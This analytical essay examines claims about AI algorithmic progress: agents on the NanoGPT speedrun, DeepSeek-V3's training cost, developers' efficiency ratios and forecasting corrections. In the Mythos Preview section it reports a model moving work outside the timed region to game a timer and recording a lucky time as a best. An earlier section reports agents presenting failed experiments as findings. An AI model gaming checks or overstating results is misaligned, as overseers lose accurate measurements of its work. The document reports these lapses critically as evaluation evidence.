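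These gains are more credible than those recorded only in an agent's own log, because they passed the contest's checks. They are also ordinary in size. The six human records that METR asked contributors about were improvements of 0.3% to 3.1%, with an average of 1.6%. METR found none of the agents' ideas deep, but could not distinguish them from a random sample of recent human ideas. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

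Aster's inventor also claims that it makes discoveries over 20 times faster than existing systems. The claim is based on a comparison with one other system on one puzzle, packing 26 circles, where Aster took 5 rounds of search and the other system took 115. The other system may be a weak baseline, and the number of rounds can vary a lot between attempts.

Bicker also reports that Aster matched the best human-made model on a brain-activity prediction task with less than 1/190 of the compute. This figure seems to compare the 576 GPU-hours used to train the human model with about 3 for Aster's final program. Aster's search took about two and a half days on one chip, and including it raises the figure to about 1/10. The human total leaves out the developers' failed experiments, so neither figure compares all the compute used in the research.

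### Old starting points and remembered answers

METR first started its agents from speedrun record 12, set in November 2024, but did not use those runs as evidence. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then added techniques from later records. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to those in three later records without mentioning the records. An agent that starts from an old program can score well by recalling later improvements, much as early contestants gained by importing known techniques. METR found no sign that any model knew of records after number 78.

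The size of an agent's gain therefore depends on its starting point. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents could change the optimizer and related settings but had no internet access. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut the steps from 3,290 to 2,726, or 17%. People had already claimed a record of 2,600 steps on the same task.

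These gains passed a strict test, so they are unlikely to be luck. However, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. Opus 4.8 cut the steps by 8% in this contest, compared with a 1.5% gain in time from record 78. The contests measure different things, but the gap is what one would expect if the agent found it easier to rebuild known methods than to improve on the best program.

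### What reruns cost and what they recover

Reruns are cheap on the speedrun. If an agent spends its full $10,000, METR's rule covers at least 60 programs. Rerunning 60 programs 40 times each, at about 86 seconds per run on eight chips, takes roughly 460 GPU-hours, not counting start-up time. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, this costs about $1,400, or 14% of the agent's budget. Averaging 40 runs cuts the random error by a factor of about 6.3.

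Prime Intellect used a check that required less compute. An agent had to train its program eight times on fixed seeds, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of the official 3.28. A program with a true average loss of exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts, so an agent that submitted 100 such programs would have about a 10% chance of passing at least once.

The same check showed that the starting program, which the contest's leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps, needed 3,290 to pass the stricter test. Comparing an agent's strictly tested result with the leaderboard's figure would therefore understate its gain by 40 steps. The human record of 2,600 steps came from a claim that the contest had not yet accepted, so the remaining gap to human performance may be overstated.

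The stronger agents tested borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when the likely gain justified the extra compute. In 42 runs, the agents found that rerunning a recipe on the same seed changed the loss much less than switching seeds did. Comparing two recipes on a shared seed can therefore reveal smaller differences for the same compute. Weaker agents often gave up on an idea after one bad run, and rerunning the winning program can't recover good ideas lost this way.

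Removing parts of a program can recover some of the performance lost to earlier changes that only appeared to help. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours to cut the step count from a human record of 2,990 to 2,930. One round of removing components and retuning the rest saved about 20 steps, because some components had been making the program worse. The agents could not beat the baseline when the company required them to use only new ideas.

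These checks work because one speedrun takes minutes. METR points out that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars to test a pretraining method on a leading model. At that cost, few developers would run the test eight times.

### Research without a score to rerun

Much research does not produce a single number that can be checked with a second run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents using Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus separate credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

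The agents completed all the engineering without help. Their main errors came from weak experiments. They proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, then rejected them after tests on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets. They presented these inconclusive failures as substantive findings. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

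The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's set-up probably doesn't explain them. Checking such work also takes a lot of time. The team spent over a hundred hours analyzing the logs, according to its summary in AI as Normal Technology.

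Submitting agents' papers to ordinary peer review is cheaper, but Kirgis and colleagues note that it again allows selection, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives an 88% chance that at least one is accepted.

### What this means for laboratories' figures

Laboratories usually report how much work their models do or how much time they save. According to METR, Anthropic reports that its Mythos model led its staff to merge eight times as much code, while a staff survey estimated that productivity rose about fourfold. METR's own survey found a rise of about twofold. Both organizations urge caution about the survey figures, and METR adds that code output is hard to translate into research productivity.

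The agent studies show why counting claimed improvements can mislead. Suppose a laboratory's researchers claim 100 improvements, of which 80 survive reruns, and its agents claim 400, of which 64 (16%) survive. The agents then account for 80% of the claims but only 44% of the real improvements. Each of the agents' improvements may also be smaller than the researchers' or less useful in other models.

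This error mainly inflates estimates of how much the agents contributed. It doesn't necessarily inflate estimates of the field's yearly progress, because trend studies use the performance of finished models. Laboratories can also rerun small experiments before adopting a change. METR tested agents working alone, so its results don't measure how much agents help a skilled researcher.

A laboratory could make its figures much easier to interpret by publishing how many changes its agents tried, the gain on new random seeds, and the age of the starting program. The starting program matters even when the measurement is precise, as in Anthropic's tests of how much its models can speed up training code.

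## Checking developers' claims of cheaper training

Companies that build large language models often announce that a new model needed far less compute than an older one. Anyone with eight suitable chips can rerun a NanoGPT record in a couple of minutes, but few people could repeat a run that occupied thousands of chips for two months. A reader can still judge how much such a claim establishes by asking five questions:

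1. Did the developer count only the final training run, or also the research and failed runs before it?
2. Which older model is the reference, and did it perform well for the compute it used?
3. How did the developer decide that the two models were equally capable?
4. Did the new model learn from the output of a larger one?
5. Did the developer publish the weights (the trained parameter values) and the training recipe, and has anyone reproduced the result?

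### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In its technical report on V3, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) answered more of these questions than most developers do. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

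| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (learning to follow instructions and reason) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

An outsider can check whether these hours were enough. By the standard approximation, pretraining took 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The other parameters are left out because the chips do almost no arithmetic for them. Over the pretraining hours, each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. An H800 can do at most about 10¹⁵ per second with 16-bit numbers, so the chips ran at roughly a third of peak speed. DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so the true share may be closer to a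 sixth. Either share is plausible, because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data.

This check can't catch a consistent misstatement, because DeepSeek supplied both the hours and the tokens. If the company had used twice as many of each, the speed per chip would come out the same. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the $6 million at face value, though he points out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens.

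DeepSeek states that its total for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told the US House science committee that it leaves out hundreds of experiments. The price of $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental rate. At $3, the same run costs $8.4 million, and buying the chips requires far more money. Amodei cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of this generation and puts their cost at about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 cost about $41 million.

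Leaving out the experiments is correct for estimating algorithmic progress, since the trend studies also count only final runs, but wrong for estimating returns to research, where the experiments are part of the input. If DeepSeek did have 50,000 chips and ran them all for a year, that would be 438 million chip-hours, 157 times V3's total. Some of those hours would have gone to serving users, and nobody outside the company knows how many went into the research behind V3.

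### The dispute over the figure

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Allen told the committee that many commentators took DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that US chip export controls had failed and that developers did not need huge numbers of advanced chips. He saw some merit in the argument about export controls but rejected the one about chip numbers.

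Much of the confusion over DeepSeek's $6 million figure came from comparing the cost of one training run with everything a US company spends. Amodei argues that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek did not do for $6 million what cost US companies billions.

*LLMs4All* (2025), a survey, compares the $5.6 million for V3's training run with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4's, a ratio of 9× to 18×. But GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $50 million to $100 million in March 2023 would have cost $4.4 million to $8.8 million in December 2024, a range that includes V3's figure. DeepSeek reports that V3 performs about as well as GPT-4o, a stronger successor to GPT-4, so V3 may have been somewhat ahead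 of the trend.

Amodei thinks V3 was on the trend "at best". He expects a model to cost 3 to 4 times less than one of equal quality from a year earlier, and he judges V3 to be about a factor of 2 worse than the leading US models, so an eightfold lower cost would be ordinary. Whether V3 beat that depends on the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he doesn't disclose. If Sonnet cost $20 million, V3 was 3.6 times cheaper, but if Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was 9 times cheaper and slightly ahead of his trend. The factor of 2 is also his own judgment, and he had reasons to present V3 as unremarkable, since he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend export controls.

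He also guessed that making R1 from V3 had been very cheap. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put that cost at about $294,000, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes the $5.6 million for V3 itself.

Whether V3 is as capable as the leading closed models depends on the test. DeepSeek reports that V3 matched or beat them on several math and coding benchmarks, trailed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on factual questions in English, and came slightly behind Sonnet on software engineering. Amodei says that Sonnet was much better at real-world coding. A fair comparison on coding would use a model that is weaker than Sonnet and presumably cheaper to train, which would shrink the saving.

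In post-training, DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a then-unreleased model in the R1 series. The 5,000 hours in the table, worth $10,000, can hardly include the training of that model. The omission is small next to the cost of pretraining, but it could matter more for V3's reasoning scores. Amodei takes no position on reports that DeepSeek had also distilled from Western models.

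DeepSeek published V3's weights and described its design and settings in detail, so anyone can confirm the number of parameters and rerun the benchmarks. It did not publish the training text, so even a group with $5.6 million to spend could not repeat the run exactly.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Amodei's essay is also one of the few public accounts of how efficiency gains accumulate inside a company. He calls each gain a compute multiplier, which means much the same as a compute-equivalent gain. He says every leading company regularly finds such gains, many around 1.2×, some around 2×, and occasionally one around 10×. One 2× gain and four 1.2× gains would together give about 4.1×, close to his guess that costs fall fourfold a year.

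His 4× isn't directly comparable to Ho and colleagues' 2.83×, because he counts better hardware and more efficient engineering as well as better algorithms. If cheaper hardware contributed 1.4× a year, for example, engineering and algorithms together would contribute about 2.9×. He also argues that companies put the savings into training smarter models, so their budgets rise even as a given level of quality gets cheaper.

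A company has good reason to check such gains before a large training run, but Amodei gives no measurements for any multiplier. A gain of 1.2× is also not much larger than the one Wen and colleagues got by retuning AdamW. Multiplying separately measured gains would repeat the error of a chained estimate. A company could avoid that error by comparing its whole new recipe with its whole old one.

### Claims against a chosen reference

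DeepSeek published amounts of compute and left others to choose the comparison. Several competitors have published only a ratio.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 (2025) claims that the model improves on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10×. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) attributes a 6× gain in training compute efficiency to new infrastructure and algorithms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that the company can match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast.

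| Claim | What the developer counted | Reference | Test of equal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, over 10× | Not stated | GPT-4 | Not stated |
| Grok 4, 6× | "Compute efficiency", including infrastructure | Not stated | Not stated |
| Muse Spark, over 10× | Pretraining FLOPs, using a curve fitted to small models | Llama 4 Maverick | The same level of performance, not specified |
| Mythos Preview, 52× | Running time of a small program | Anthropic's starting code | The same correctness checks |

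**GPT-4.5.** OpenAI's claimed 10× gain in computational efficiency could refer to the compute needed to train a model to a given quality or the compute needed to run it. The second reading is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.5's price, which was higher than GPT-4o's, and with OpenAI's description of the model as "very large and compute-intensive". On the first reading, a 10× gain over the 23 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 is about 3.2× a year, close to the trend studies' estimates. This is only weak support for those estimates, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured the gain.

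A different tenfold figure circulated at the same time. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Simon Willison relays Andrej Karpathy's comment that the improvements were limited considering a 10× increase in training. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* likewise infers that OpenAI may have used ten times more computation than before. A forecaster who confuses the two figures would count extra computation as better algorithms. If both are right, effective compute rose about 100-fold.

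The efficiency claim appeared in the same sentence as the statement that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* notes that OpenAI's updated system card no longer includes that statement.

**Grok 4.** xAI made its 6× claim while describing the reinforcement learning that refines the model's reasoning after pretraining. The figure includes infrastructure improvements, so part of it may come from keeping chips busier rather than from using fewer FLOPs. If busier chips accounted for a factor of 2, algorithms would account for only 3×.

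Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If that tenfold increase is in compute actually used and the 6× efficiency gain applies in full, effective compute for reinforcement learning rose about 60-fold. If the tenfold figure already includes the efficiency gain, the compute actually used rose less than twofold. The first reading fits xAI's wording better.

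Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million H100-hours, about 88 times V3's chip-hours. The estimate starts from known details of Grok 3 and relies on an assumption about how much xAI scaled up from there, so it can't serve as an independent test of the 6× figure. xAI had not published a model card or described its training methods when Grok 4 launched, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

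Of the three model developers, Meta explains its method most clearly, in its claim about Muse Spark. It trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a curve of performance against compute, and compared the FLOPs needed to reach a given level of performance. This tests the whole recipe at once, so overlapping gains from individual changes can't inflate the total.

Maverick may be a weak baseline for measuring Muse Spark's efficiency. Meta describes Muse Spark as the first product of a "ground-up overhaul" and says it spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining software and methods. A company seldom replaces a training recipe that is close to the best available. If Maverick needed three times as much compute as the best models of its date, a tenfold gain over it would be a gain of only 3.3× over those models. Meta also claims that Muse Spark is significantly more efficient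 than the leading base models available for comparison. This claim would be more informative than the comparison with Maverick if Meta gave a ratio for it, though it would still exclude models that developers keep private.

Extrapolating from the curve adds uncertainty, as it did in the LSTM experiments. If Meta's small models used a thousandth of the compute of a full run, and the curve overstated the exponent for the new recipe by 5%, reaching the target would take about 44% more compute than predicted, and a predicted 10× gain would be about 7×. Meta doesn't state how far it extrapolated.

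**Mythos Preview.** Anthropic gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing the checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports speedups of 16.5× for Opus 4.5, 34× for Opus 4.6 and 51.9× for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be treated as a real-world training speedup. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup. Mythos Preview's code is 13 times as fast as the code that researcher would have produced, while Opus 4's is slower.

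Comparisons between models are sounder because the weakness of the starting code cancels out. Mythos Preview's programs ran about 1.5 times as fast as those of Opus 4.6. Comparisons with people are less complete because Anthropic gives no figure for how far a human would get in a week. If each further 4× speedup took another four to eight hours, a person would reach 52× in 11 to 23 hours, but further gains may come much faster or slower. On another task, speeding up a small routine, Anthropic equates a 4× speedup with one hour of human work, 200× with eight hours and 300× with forty.

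In some attempts at the training task, Mythos Preview moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. Anthropic excluded attempts with such problems, and people checked the highest scores by hand. In a separate optimization job, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky time 1.4% below its stable median as a new best. The checks on the training task make the 52× figure credible as a measurement, but they don't make the starting program more representative of a real training run.

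Anthropic also followed up on several early claims by its staff that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

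### What outsiders can verify

Third-party estimates work well when a developer publishes either the model's size and token count or its chip-hours, and best when it publishes both, as DeepSeek did. They are weakest for training after pretraining. Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that there is too little public data on the compute used in that stage to work out a trend. This makes xAI's claim almost untestable.

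Researchers can also rebuild part of a published recipe at small scale, as they did in the optimizer reruns. Such a test of V3 could show whether DeepSeek's design saves compute in small models, but it would not confirm the cost of the full run. Meta released Maverick's weights but not those of Muse Spark, which The Decoder calls Meta's first frontier model without open weights. *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Meta could publish the FLOPs and scores of the small models behind its curves, which would make its claim much easier to check without revealing the recipe.

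There are proposals for stronger methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could check that a data center has not carried out a forbidden training run. The operator would record what its chips did, and a verifier would rerun a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few to hide a violation.

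The same procedure could test a cost claim. Rerunning 1% of V3's training would take about 28,000 chip-hours, or $56,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. Checking the register would be harder. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, a second run the size of V3 would take about 0.6% of their capacity for a year, so an auditor would have to account for nearly every chip-hour to rule one out. Scher and Thiergart call trusted facilities for such reruns "a tall order" and think most of the methods they describe need years of development. They are more optimistic about inspections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which need no new technology.

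The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give the record to regulators on request. It exempts many openly released models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and V3 used about a third of that, 3.3 × 10²⁴.

A company can also show confidential evidence to chosen reviewers. Anthropic found that its models' capabilities improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on where it split the trend. It attributes the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, but says the details are too sensitive to publish. It gave outside reviewers more detail, and everyone else has to rely on the reviewers' judgment.

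None of these methods would settle whether the reference model was a fair baseline. A complete register of chip-hours could show how much compute Meta used on Maverick, but not how much less a better-tuned version would have needed. Finding that out would require carefully retraining Maverick, and Meta has little reason to pay for that because it has just replaced the model.

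## Discounting a reported rate of progress in a forecast

A forecaster who can't verify a developer's claimed rate of progress still has to choose a rate. Anson Ho surveyed published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter and found error ranges from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The estimates vary partly because the studies measure different things, so choosing the right rate matters more than taking a fixed percentage off whichever one is available.

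The choice of rate matters a lot because progress compounds. Over five years, progress of 3× a year cuts the compute needed by a factor of 243, while 1.6× a year cuts it by a factor of about 10. If training compute grows 4.1× a year, as it has for notable models, a developer progressing at the slower rate would need 2.2 more years of growth to make up the difference.

### A four-step procedure

1. Name the quantity the forecast needs, such as the fall in compute needed to copy an existing model.
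2. Find out how researchers produced the reported rate, because each method has its own typical errors.
3. Correct the rate in logarithms, so that errors in a multi-year total become errors in a yearly rate.
4. Widen the interval to allow for uncertainty about the correction.

The third step can use one formula:

ln R′ = s × ln R − (ln E) / T

R is the reported yearly rate and R′ is the corrected one. The share s is the part of the measured progress that applies to the forecaster's question. T is the number of years the study covers. E is a one-off error in the total, such as one caused by a badly trained starting model, and it is below 1 if the study missed gains.

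A one-off error has less effect on the annual rate as the period gets longer. The 44-fold fall in compute since AlexNet works out to 1.72× a year over seven years. Stopping AlexNet's training earlier would have made the fall 30-fold, so E is 1.47 and the corrected rate is 1.63×. An error in s has the same effect on the annual rate however long the period. In the experiment on model recipes and training data, multiplying the separate rates gave 1.87× a year, but the combined gain, in logarithms, was only 71% of that. Setting s to 0.71 lowers the rate to about 1.57×.

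Suppose a reported rate of 3× is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way, and the correction is uncertain by a factor of 2. If the two errors are independent, their logarithms (0.41 and 0.69) combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.80, or a factor of 2.2. The interval is then 1.3× to 6.7×. Averaging several studies doesn't narrow this interval much if they use the same models and compute estimates.

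| How researchers produced the rate | Likely direction of error | Evidence for its size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the gains in successive papers | Too high | In Wen and colleagues' reruns, optimizers kept between 0% and 78% of their claimed gains, in logarithms |
| Counting the compute needed to match a fixed old model | Too high if the old model was badly trained, too low for new capabilities | 44× since AlexNet, or 30× if its training had stopped earlier |
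| Fitting a trend to many published models | Unknown | A true 1.57× a year came out as 1.18× or 2.53× in Whitfill's simulations |
| Drawing a line through record models over a few months | Usually too high | 16.5× a year, or 5.6× if the first model used twice the compute it needed |
| Rebuilding old methods in small experiments | Too low for gains that grow with compute, too high for gains that shrink | A total of 3,360× becomes 485× or 35,860× if the gap between two fitted slopes changes by a quarter |
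| Running an open contest | Too high while contestants catch up, too low if the rules fix the training data | 6.5× a year during the NanoGPT speedrun, 1.6× when spread over the years since 2019 |
| Taking a developer's announced ratio | Usually too high | A claimed 10× is 3.3× if the reference model used three times the compute of its best rivals |

A forecast that uses developers' figures can also count one gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60% of peak speed. The company buys more chips, the extra communication between them lowers their speed to 40% of peak, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5× gain in efficiency, but a forecaster who has already counted the extra chips at 60% should leave that gain out.

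### Matching an existing capability more cheaply

A policy researcher forecasting how soon a dangerous capability will spread needs the catch-up rate, which seems to depend on how new the capability is. Scher's lines through record models, which mostly follow recent capabilities, have a median slope of 16× a year. The rate has often been much lower for older capabilities.

*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares two models on the general-knowledge test MMLU. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022 after training with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. Alibaba's Qwen-14B scored 66.3% in September 2023 with 2.5 × 10²³, which implies that the training compute needed for roughly this score fell by about 1.7× a year. This was the only usable pair, because few models trained with so little compute have scores on the same old tests. The post also describes a trend of 10× a year on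 MMLU over three years, so progress on older capabilities isn't always slow.

Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Karpathy's program nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about 6× of that 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100× works out to about 1.9× a year over seven years.

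Prices for running models follow a similar pattern. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked how much it cost in 2024 and 2025 to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. The cost fell 31× a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7× a year for the lowest-scoring group. Their overall estimate is 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× after restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. These are the costs of using models, not training them, and developers can lower them by distilling large models into small ones.

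Suppose a newly reached capability takes 10²⁵ FLOPs today. A forecaster could start from Scher's estimate of 16× a year and assume that the first model used twice the compute it needed. If the trend line covers one year, correcting for that excess halves the rate to 8×. Distillation should stay in the estimate, because someone copying a capability can use it. Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year is a reasonable range, although it describes software progress in general. After one year, the capability would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, with a range from 2 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴. The comparisons with older models suggest lowering the rate towards 2× in later years instead of compounding 8× for five years.

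### Improving at a small, fixed scale

A university laboratory whose training runs stay near 10¹⁸ FLOPs gains little from methods that help only at large scale. The experiment on recipes and data gives 1.57× a year near that scale, and the NanoGPT speedrun gives 1.61×. Only the first figure includes better training data, so the two agree less well than they appear to. Gundlach got 2.2× a year after adding data to the speedrun's gains.

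Estimates for still smaller runs are lower. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which excludes gains from better data, is about 1.35× a year over a decade. A starting rate of 1.6× a year, with a range of 1.35× to 2.2×, fits all of these results. Over five years, that compounds to about 10×, with a range of 4.5× to 52×. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the 243× that a rate of 3× a year would give.

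Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large computing budgets have gained much more from better algorithms than those with small budgets. A national average or a rate taken from leading models would therefore mislead a forecaster estimating what small groups can do without copying larger models.

### Improving the frontier if compute stopped growing

A chip shortage or a legal cap could hold the largest training runs at a constant size. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a gain of 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023 and attributed 12% of its logarithm to changes that help equally at every scale. The natural logarithm of 2.1 is 0.742, and 12% of that is 0.089, so these changes alone give a gain of 1.09× a year, or about 1.5× over five years.

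The 12% figure doesn't depend on the long extrapolation from small LSTMs. It comes from a 2.6× gain over 11 years, which would still be 1.09× a year if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were much smaller than estimated.

This rate is a lower bound on the progress to expect from the historical record, partly because it omits better training data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found most older web datasets were within 3× of one another in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs and claimed a 10× gain for its own new dataset. Spreading those gains over the same 11 years raises the rate to between 1.2× and 1.35× a year. Using the faster data gain of 1.51× a year from the experiment covering 2019 to 2025 raises it to about 1.65×, but that experiment used much smaller training runs.

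The calculation also assumes that nobody invents a new architecture. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the other 88%, and the advantage of transformers grows with compute. But a developer who had always trained at the 2023 scale would still have immediately cut the compute it needed by a factor of about 350 by switching. A similar invention under a cap on compute would produce a large gain at once, but researchers might have trouble recognizing it because such ideas can look modest, or even harmful, in small tests.

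In their Rosetta Stone study of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues reached a far more optimistic answer. They found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year and estimated that it would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, just over half as fast, if training compute stayed fixed. The 0.3 units correspond to their estimate that algorithms become 6× more compute-efficient each year. This assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and the 0.3 estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units across model families.

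A forecaster could reasonably start with a range of 1.2× to 1.65× and widen it to cover 1.09× to 6×. Progress could also be slower than 1.09×, and under Cunningham and colleagues' extreme formula it would eventually stop until compute grew again.

### How forecasting models use the rate

Most forecasting models estimate when the product of training compute and software efficiency will reach some target. An error in the software rate has little effect on the forecast if the forecaster fitted the model to recent capabilities and compute keeps growing at the same rate, because the fit makes the two rates together match past progress. If compute growth changes, the error in the software rate makes the forecast less accurate.

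A model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, shows why. Its August 2026 update put the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, at 161 and rising 15 points a year. The model assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year. The table shows how many of the 15 points would come from software under three assumed rates of software progress, which is also how many points a year the index would rise if training compute stopped growing.

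| Assumed software progress | Points a year with compute growing | Points a year with compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 15 | 6.6 |
| 1.6× a year | 15 | 3.8 |
| 1.09× a year | 15 | 0.9 |

Correcting 3× to 1.09× would not change the forecast while compute grew fourfold a year, but would cut the pace by a factor of seven if compute stopped growing. The AI Futures Project's own parameters are more complicated because its model also includes research done by AI systems.

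Few forecasts apply an explicit discount for weak baselines or for gains that depend on scale.

| Forecast | How it treats the rate | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Smooth exponential gains at any level of compute, according to Gundlach and colleagues | None for scale |
| AI Futures Project (August 2026) | Fits recent capabilities and assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms | Judgment only: one forecaster lengthens the result, one lowers its confidence, and one brings it forward by a month |
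| Epoch AI's GATE | Multiplies software efficiency by compute | None for scale in its measure of effective compute |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Starts from the rate for image recognition | A multiplier for the difference between fields |
| Cotra's and Davidson's earlier forecasts | Software progress lowers the compute needed for advanced AI | Lower rates, partly because researchers aim at benchmarks |

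*GATE* (2025), which models how AI automation would affect the economy, acknowledges that effective compute ignores differences between scales and that efficiency may improve faster for existing capabilities than for new ones. Its developers still use the measure because they consider it a useful approximation and because major AI companies use it in planning. The multiplier in the Epoch AI tool came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff.

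The AI Futures Project has made larger changes to other parts of its forecast. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, in significant part because the forecasters expected AI tools to speed up research less before then. In August 2026 they judged that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. This comparison gives an overall discount but does not show which assumption was wrong.

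The forecasters also discounted developers' reports of how much AI helps their staff. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up programmers. In surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. If uplift were now 4× and kept growing at that rate, it would reach 20× in about five months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, associates 20× with an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding. He puts current uplift at 2× and the doubling time at five months, so uplift would take about 21 months to reach 20×.

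The forecaster had good reason to discount the surveys. Employees probably overestimate their own gains, and the two survey figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later is a geometric mean. A constant exaggeration would cancel out of the growth rate, but a change in who answers or how the company averages the answers would not.

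### Whether AI research could accelerate itself

The rate of algorithmic progress matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research, improve their own software, and use the improved software to do research faster. Progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of chips if r, the returns to research, is above 1.

Forethought, a research organization, argues that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. It also considers two obstacles, the limit that a fixed supply of chips puts on how many experiments researchers can run at once and the time needed to train each new generation of AI. The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August 2026, which lowered the model's probability of very fast acceleration.

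Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It assumes a log-uniform distribution over that range, which implies a 58% chance that r is above 1. Of Ho's two corrections to such estimates, one raises them and the other lowers them.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have pointed out that the usual assumption of 3× a year for software progress is too low. Ho's figure of 10× a year would multiply r by 2.1 and make an explosion more likely.

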